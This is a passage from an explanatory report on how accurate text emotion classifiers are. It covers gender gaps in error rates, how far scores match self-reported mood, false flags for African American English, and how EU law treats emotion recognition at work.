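The pre-registered part of the study covered nine classifiers, of which three were word lists, including VADER and LIWC, and six were fine-tuned models. Valence error was significantly higher for men in all 18 comparisons, which tested each classifier separately on positive and negative posts. It was also higher for men in 43 of 45 comparisons by emotion and 115 of 144 by mood tag, and was never significantly higher for women. The gap in salience error was even larger, although not every classifier can return "neutral".

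Smirnov and colleagues later added nine language models, all of which had higher valence and salience errors for men. They treat this part as exploratory because they hadn't planned it. To protect users' privacy, they ran only models that fitted on their own computers, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

The counts overstate the evidence because every comparison uses the same collection of posts. The significance test also treats posts as independent, although each person wrote about 12 on average. With 1.7 million posts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The consistent direction is still informative, because classifiers made more errors on both men's positive posts and their negative ones. If they had only interpreted men's posts as more negative, they would have made fewer errors on the negative ones.

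Every post in the study had a positive or negative tag, so the study can't show whether classifiers wrongly detect emotion more often in women's posts. A classifier that more readily labels women's writing as emotional would miss less of their real emotion but might also find emotion in their neutral posts.

### Why classifiers miss more in men's posts

One possible cause is that the people who label training data misread the emotions in men's writing. Smirnov and colleagues tested this on enISEAR, a set of 1,001 descriptions of events that made their authors feel a particular emotion. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and guessed the emotion from a list of seven. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. With a majority vote for each description, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, and the difference between men and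 women was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Human readers show a similar gap, but this doesn't prove that classifiers learn it from them. Men's descriptions may contain fewer clues, in which case people and classifiers would have the same difficulty independently.

Results from the word lists support that explanation. VADER's raters scored words out of context, so they could not have misread men's posts, yet VADER also made more errors for men. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) similarly concluded from word-list scores of hotel and restaurant reviews that men's sentiment was harder to detect because it was less explicit.

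A second study, Thelwall's *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (2018), used the same kind of reviews to test whether a shortage of men's text in the training data could explain why classifiers do worse on men's reviews. Thelwall trained classifiers to predict the star rating that reviewers had given, so the correct answer again came from the author. For three-star hotels, the predictions of a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders had a correlation of about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's. Even classifiers trained only on men's reviews did better on women's. Each set contained equal numbers of reviews at every rating, so the gap wasn't caused by women giving more extreme ratings.

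The gap in Thelwall's study is small, and the classifiers are old. Thelwall also inferred gender from first names and discarded about 70% of the reviews because the name was too short or ambiguous. But the results from star ratings point in the same direction as those from mood tags, which are a different kind of self-report.

*Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language* (2024) applied common word lists to interviews with people in a simulated team competition. Women expressed more emotion on average, but the study found no evidence of predictive bias by gender. Predictive bias usually means that the same score predicts an outcome differently for two groups. A tool could be free of this bias and still miss more of men's emotions than women's, so this finding doesn't directly contradict that of Smirnov and colleagues.

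Results that favour men come from voice recordings. In the WhatsApp study by Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, models trained on psychologists' labels were about 10 points more accurate for men. In the results of Upadhyay and colleagues, whether men or women were favoured depended on the emotion, model and dataset. Both studies used listeners' labels, and a voice contains clues that text lacks, so they don't show how accurate classifiers are on men's posts.

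### How large a false difference can be

Researchers often compare how many posts express an emotion in two groups. If a classifier misses emotion more often in men's posts than in women's, women can look more emotional than men even when there is no real difference. Smirnov and colleagues call the size of this false difference the bias attribution factor.

Suppose that the same share of posts, f, expresses sadness in both groups. The classifier misses a share e of the women's sad posts and e + d of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in f × (1 − e) of all the women's posts and f × (1 − e − d) of all the men's. Dividing the women's figure by the men's and subtracting 1 gives the relative difference:

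k = f(1 − e) ÷ f(1 − e − d) − 1 = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e − d) − 1

The true share f cancels out, so the false difference k is the same whether sadness is common or rare. With e = 0.30 and d = 0.05, k is 0.70 ÷ 0.65 − 1 = 0.077, or about 8%. If 20% of posts in each group are really sad, the classifier finds sadness in 14% of the women's posts and 13% of the men's.

On TalkLife, the factor exceeded 10% for nearly half of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and it reached about 50% for some. The table shows the average across classifiers for some tags.

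| Mood tag | Average false difference |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Anxious | 12.4% |
| Happy | 9.7% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

The factor is three times as large for "Furious" as for "Angry", although the two words mean nearly the same thing. The factor may depend on how people use a particular tag as well as on the emotion itself, so these figures shouldn't serve as correction factors on other platforms.

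The formula also covers only the most extreme case, in which one group is all women and the other all men. If women write 60% of the posts in one group and 40% in the other, the classifier in the example detects 68% of the sad posts in the first and 67% in the second, so the false difference shrinks from 8% to 1.5%.

This matters for studies of public mood over time. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in how much men and women post could look like a change in emotion. They compare their factor with reported changes after major events, such as a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. A change in who posts could explain small changes, but not a 40% rise. Even with the factor for "Excited", a rise in women's share of posts from 40% to 60% would produce an apparent increase of only about 4%.

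False alarms also change the size of the difference. If the classifier finds sadness in 10% of the posts that aren't sad, for both genders, it reports 22% for women and 21% for men, a false difference of 5% instead of 8%. If it raises more false alarms for women, the difference could be larger than the formula gives.

Thelwall suggests measuring accuracy separately for each gender and correcting the results. If the classifier raises no false alarms, dividing the measured rates of 14% and 13% by the detection rates of 0.70 and 0.65 gives the true figure of 20% for both genders. This correction requires knowing the authors' genders and the classifier's error rates on the same kind of text. It can correct a group total, but it can't identify the individual posts that the classifier missed.

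### What an author's label can get wrong

A mood tag records how the author felt, which the text of the post may not show. Someone who feels sad might tag a post "Sad" but use it to thank friends for their support. A classifier that labels the text positive is right about the text, but the study counts this as a valence error. If men more often write posts that don't match their mood, the classifier will have a higher error rate on men's posts even if it interprets everyone's words equally well.

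Bagdon and colleagues asked authors separately about the emotions they felt and the emotions they expressed. When the main felt emotion differed from the main expressed one, F1 against the expressed emotion was lower by .25 for readers and .21 for models. Authors often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely added emotions they hadn't felt. The researchers suggest that people may express emotions that are more socially acceptable than the ones they feel.

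Careless tagging could also create a gap between men and women. Suppose a classifier that returns only positive or negative misclassifies 20% of posts by each gender, but 5% of women's posts and 10% of men's are mistakenly tagged with the opposite sentiment. The measured error would be 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% for women and 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26% for men. The TalkLife data can't rule this out. The enISEAR result makes it less likely to be the whole explanation, because enISEAR's writers were given an emotion and described an event, instead of tagging a post.

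There is no outside check on what someone felt. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels writers gave their own posts had no reasonable basis in the text, but kept them because the writers might still have been reporting their feelings accurately. Hryhoryeva and colleagues mention writers who gave the same rating every time. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people who rated how understood and cared for they felt mostly used the top of the scale. If one group does this more than another, the two groups' ratings will differ even when their feelings don't. Memory adds further error when people label old posts, as they did for Bagdon and colleagues.

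A fixed list of emotions may not include the right one. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, participants sometimes reported that no available label fitted their emotion, an option the outside annotators never chose. On TalkLife, the researchers analysed only 16 of the 64 tags, so the results leave out people who preferred other tags for their moods.

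The gap may also differ outside TalkLife, whose users are mostly young and joined a platform meant for sharing feelings. It could be larger elsewhere if men who join such a platform write more openly than other men, or smaller where everyone is guarded if women feel especially free to describe their emotions on TalkLife. The study covers only posts in English, and too few people gave a gender other than male or female for separate analysis.

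To find the cause of the gap, researchers would need men and women to report, for each post, both what they felt and what they meant to express. If classifiers matched what men and women meant to express equally well but missed more of what men felt, the missing emotion would probably not be in the text, so a better classifier couldn't recover it. If classifiers also missed more of what men meant to express, training on labels from male authors might help.

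## What a score can and cannot say about one person

There is evidence that scores match people's own reports of their mood only loosely, so a score should not be treated as a measurement of the writer's mood. When an emotion is uncommon, many of the messages a classifier flags for it are false alarms. Scoring more messages from the same person doesn't remove errors caused by how that person, or that person's group, writes. These problems are strong reasons not to judge individuals by their scores, but weaker reasons against some other uses.

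### Comparing scores with mood questionnaires

*Sochiatrist* (Massachi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared students' private messages with the students' own reports of their mood. For about two weeks, 25 Brown University students filled in a questionnaire three times a day, at random moments. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each of ten positive words, such as "excited", and ten negative words, such as "upset", described them right then. Adding up each set of ratings gives a positive and a negative mood score, each between 10 and 50.

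The researchers collected the messages the students sent and sampled 110 questionnaires. For each questionnaire, VADER and LIWC scored the student's messages from the 12 hours before and after it. Three of the researchers also read these messages, agreed on an estimate of both mood scores, and noted whether they felt confident. The table shows how strongly each method's estimates correlated with the students' own scores.

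| | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| VADER | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Human reviewers | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Human reviewers, 21 confident cases | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The human reviewers did no better than VADER on negative mood, and their small lead on positive mood could be due to chance. The figures for the cases where the reviewers were confident are even less certain because there were only 21 such cases. The true value behind the 0.45 could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the 0.38 is not statistically significant. The students' negative moods were also much stronger in these cases, averaging 28 points compared with 17 in the whole sample, so there was more for the reviewers to notice.

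For comparison, Massachi and colleagues list earlier studies of public Facebook and Twitter posts, which found correlations of at most 0.16. Correlations for diary entries and recorded speech were 0.21 to 0.29. Private messages may reveal more than public posts because people edit them less. But the earlier studies asked about people's mood in general rather than at one moment, which could explain part of the difference.

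The design may have made the task harder than necessary. The reviewers saw only the students' own messages, not the replies. They also read a full day of messages to estimate a mood at one moment. However, when the researchers tried shorter periods for VADER and LIWC, the full day gave the best results overall.

Some of the errors would be hard for any reader to avoid. When one student mentioned winning money, the reviewers guessed a positive mood of 35, but the student had reported 13. Another wrote about being emotionally and physically exhausted, yet scored high on both negative mood (35) and positive mood (34). Across the sample, positive and negative mood were almost unrelated, but the reviewers tended to assume that more of one meant less of the other. A classifier with a single scale from negative to positive has the same assumption built in.

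### What a correlation of 0.3 leaves unexplained

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%, which leaves 91% unexplained.

The effect on prediction is just as small. Positive mood in the sample had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is the typical error from always guessing the average. A predictor with a correlation of 0.3 reduces this error to 7.9 × √(1 − 0.09) = 7.5 points. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, using this predictor to guess which of two random questionnaires came from the happier moment gives the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.45, the guess is right about 65% of the time.

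The questionnaire also measures mood imperfectly, which lowers the correlation, but correcting for this would not change much. If 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences in mood, a perfect questionnaire would raise the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.34 (0.30 ÷ √0.8).

A correlation across many people can also overstate how well a score tracks any one of them. The 110 questionnaires came from 25 students, four to six from each. Suppose one student is usually cheerful and another is usually gloomy, and their writing reflects it. Their scores would correlate with their moods even if the classifier failed to detect either student's bad days. Someone who wants to know how a particular person is doing today needs the correlation between scores and moods within that person's own messages.

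### Newer models and self-reported mood

VADER and LIWC are old tools, and language models do better on some texts. In the competition submission by Hryhoryeva and colleagues, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.667 with service workers' own valence ratings. That correlation accounts for about 44% of the variation in the ratings and means GPT-5 would put two entries in the right order about 73% of the time. But the workers' entries answered a direct question about feelings, which few private messages do. The competition's measure also combines differences between writers with changes within each writer, so a model can raise its result by recognising who is generally happier.

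In another part of the competition, systems had to forecast how a writer's rating would change by the next entry. A simple model that used only the writer's latest rating reached a correlation of 0.615 for valence, while a version that also used the text reached 0.430. The best system that Hryhoryeva and colleagues built for this task used no text. Part of this success comes from the limits of the rating scale, since someone who has just given the top rating can only repeat it or go lower. Still, a single earlier self-rating was more useful than the text for following one person over time.

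A rise in sentiment may not come with a clear improvement in mood. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial, compared a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills with a general one. The sentiment of participants' writing improved more with the mindfulness chatbot, but the moods they reported by choosing an emoji did not differ significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect a real difference in mood, or participants may have picked up the mindfulness chatbot's calm vocabulary. A developer who measured only sentiment would have reported a benefit that was not clear in participants' own mood ratings.

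Some researchers have stopped using classifiers for this purpose. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play chatbots, used questionnaires and emoji ratings instead because text expresses emotional states only weakly. No published study appears to have repeated the test on private messages with current language models, so we don't know how far these models would improve on 0.3.

### How often a flag is right

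Many organisations only want to know which messages are angry and don't need an exact mood score. The relevant measure is then precision, which depends partly on how common anger is.

The table applies two of SpanEmo's false positive rates for anger to 1,000 messages. The rates, from the study by Dorn and colleagues, are 25% for tweets with little AAE and 60% for AAE-dense tweets. The other two inputs are assumptions: 20% of the messages are angry, and the classifier detects 80% of the angry ones.

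| | False positive rate of 25% | False positive rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Angry and flagged | 200 × 0.80 = 160 | 200 × 0.80 = 160 |
| Not angry but flagged | 800 × 0.25 = 200 | 800 × 0.60 = 480 |
| All flagged messages | 360 | 640 |
| **Precision** | 160 ÷ 360 = 44% | 160 ÷ 640 = 25% |

More than half of the flags are wrong in the first case, and three quarters are wrong in the second. A flag in the second case is also almost uninformative, because it raises the chance that a message is angry only from 20% to 25%.

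GPT-4o-mini had lower false positive rates on the same tweets, about 7% for those with little AAE and 21% for AAE-dense ones. Under the same assumptions, its precision would be 74% and 49%, respectively, so about half of the AAE-dense messages it flagged would still be flagged wrongly.

If only 5% of messages were angry, GPT-4o-mini's figures would drop to 38% and 17%. If 20% of messages were angry, a classifier that detected 80% of the angry ones would need a false positive rate of about 1% for 95% of its flags to be correct. An organisation can't calculate these figures from the developer's published accuracy, because it needs error rates for its own kind of messages and an estimate of how common the emotion is in them.

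### What averaging removes

Averaging a person's scores over many messages reduces random errors, such as those caused by typos. It doesn't remove errors tied to the person, such as when dry humour makes someone sound hostile, or to a whole group, such as when the classifier scores a dialect as angry.

In an invented example, random error typically moves an anger score by 0.30 and error tied to the person moves it by 0.10, each up or down, while error tied to the group adds 0.05 to the score of everyone in the group. When scores are averaged, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of messages, and error tied to the person shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

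| Average of | Random error | Error tied to the person | Error tied to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 messages from one person | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 messages from each of 100 people | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The group error is hard to notice in a single message, but when 10,000 messages are averaged, it is by far the largest error left, and the average looks very precise. Smirnov and colleagues used their bias attribution factor to calculate the false differences between men and women, which also stay the same however many posts a study includes.

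Adding up a person's flags can make the effect of biased error rates worse. Suppose an employer investigates anyone with at least six of 50 messages flagged as angry, and two employees each send 50 calm messages. The first uses little AAE and the second uses a lot, so at GPT-4o-mini's error rates they can expect about 3.5 and 10.5 false flags respectively. If the errors are independent, the first employee has a 13% chance of reaching six flags and the second has a 97% chance. A threshold that the employer may see as a safeguard therefore turns a threefold difference in error rates into a near-certain investigation for the second employee.

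Comparing a group or person with their own past avoids part of this problem. If a classifier always adds 0.05 to a group's score, the bias cancels out when a researcher subtracts last month's average from this month's. It cancels only partly when the classifier gives yes-or-no labels. Suppose real anger rises from 20% to 30% of messages in two groups, and the classifier detects 80% of it in both. If the false positive rate is 25% in the first group, the measured share rises from 36% to 41.5%. If the rate is 60% in the second, the measured share rises from 64% to 66%. The direction is right in both cases, but the second group's anger seems to have hardly changed.

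The comparison also fails if the kind of writing changes. A person who starts a new job may send fewer jokes to friends and more polite messages to colleagues, and the score may fall even though they feel no calmer.

### Where scores can be useful

Studies of large groups can detect effects that nobody could see in one conversation. *The rippling dynamics of valenced messages in naturalistic youth chat* analysed hundreds of millions of chat-room messages between young people. After a strongly positive or negative message, the chat sped up by 0.1 to 0.4 messages per minute, starting 2 seconds later and continuing for about a minute. This finding is about how people respond to such messages, so it doesn't depend on knowing what each sender felt.

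Another argument for scores is that the alternative is often a human outsider, who may do no better. Language models came closer than outside readers to authors' own labels in the study by Li and colleagues, and VADER matched the human reviewers on negative mood. An organisation that would otherwise pay strangers to read messages may therefore lose little accuracy by using a model. But reading by outsiders is itself a weak method, and this comparison leaves out the option of asking the person. Massachi and colleagues recommend treating only self-reports as the true measure of mood.

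Asking people how they feel has drawbacks too. The students could earn up to $60, more than half of it for completing nearly all of the questionnaires, and few people would answer three times a day for years. People may also hide distress from an employer or a teacher. Scores could fill the gaps between occasional self-reports, provided that somebody keeps checking the scores against new self-reports.

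The person who wrote the messages is in the best position to use an uncertain score, because they can reject it. Massachi and colleagues suggest that people could use message analysis to notice what affects their mood, or bring a timeline to a therapist. In their study, students entered their own passwords and could remove any message before sharing the rest. In a personal version, the data could stay on the user's device. The students said they liked tracking their mood, but they had done so through questionnaires rather than message scores, so the study doesn't show that such scores help people reflect. Someone might even believe a wrong score and conclude that a good week had been a bad one.

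Each use needs its own evidence:

| Use | What to compare the scores with | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a group over time | Regular self-reports from a sample of the group | Whether both measures move together, and whether error rates or the mix of writers have changed |
| Comparing two groups | Authors' own labels from both groups | False positive and false negative rates for each group |
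| Personal reflection | The user's own ratings over several weeks | The correlation within each user, and whether users find the scores helpful or misleading |
| Offering someone support | A proper assessment of people with and without flags | Precision and missed cases in each group, at the real frequency of distress |

Using scores for discipline or hiring is harder to justify, even with good evidence of this kind. If a message is abusive, a manager can read it and judge what it says, and the sender can explain it. An anger score adds a guess about the sender's feelings, which the sender cannot disprove.

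### Emotion recognition at work and in schools under EU law

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act but left this ban in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

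In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), the European Commission counts job applicants and self-employed people as part of the workplace, but interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. This is data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, such as their faces, voices or movements. The table is based on the guidelines' examples.

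| System | Prohibited by this ban? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | No |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Yes |
| An employer uses emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression | Yes |
| A school uses emotion recognition to measure students' interest | Yes |
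| An employer infers emotions from how employees type | Yes |
| An employer infers emotions only from what employees write | No |

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress or well-being. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results aren't shared with the personnel department and can't affect anyone's job.

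The position on text is less settled than it looks in the table. The ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits it to systems that use such data because of the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the ban more widely. The Commission also doesn't say whether the ban applies when an employer transcribes calls and scores only the words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions.

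The evidence on accuracy doesn't support this distinction between voice and text. The Act's stated reasons for concern are that emotion recognition has limited reliability and that people express emotion differently, even from one situation to another. Both problems also occur in text.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classifies emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. These begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025; timeline last updated October 2026). Text analysis also falls outside this category, but a text tool that ranks applicants or evaluates employees may count as high-risk under the Act's separate employment rules.

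Data protection law can also apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric. The same reasoning could apply to an employee's written messages.

Platform workers, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers who get their jobs through an app, are due to have stronger protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, to infer that state from other data, or to process workers' private conversations. These bans aren't limited to biometric data, so they cover text. A worker's consent doesn't lift them,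 according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

Most of these workers don't have that protection yet, because a directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Four of the 27 countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026).

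An auditor who wants to compare a classifier's error rates by ethnic origin needs data that EU law normally restricts. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. A company that scores only text can therefore have a legal basis for checking whether its classifier makes more errors for some ethnic groups, even if the Act doesn't treat the classifier as high-risk.
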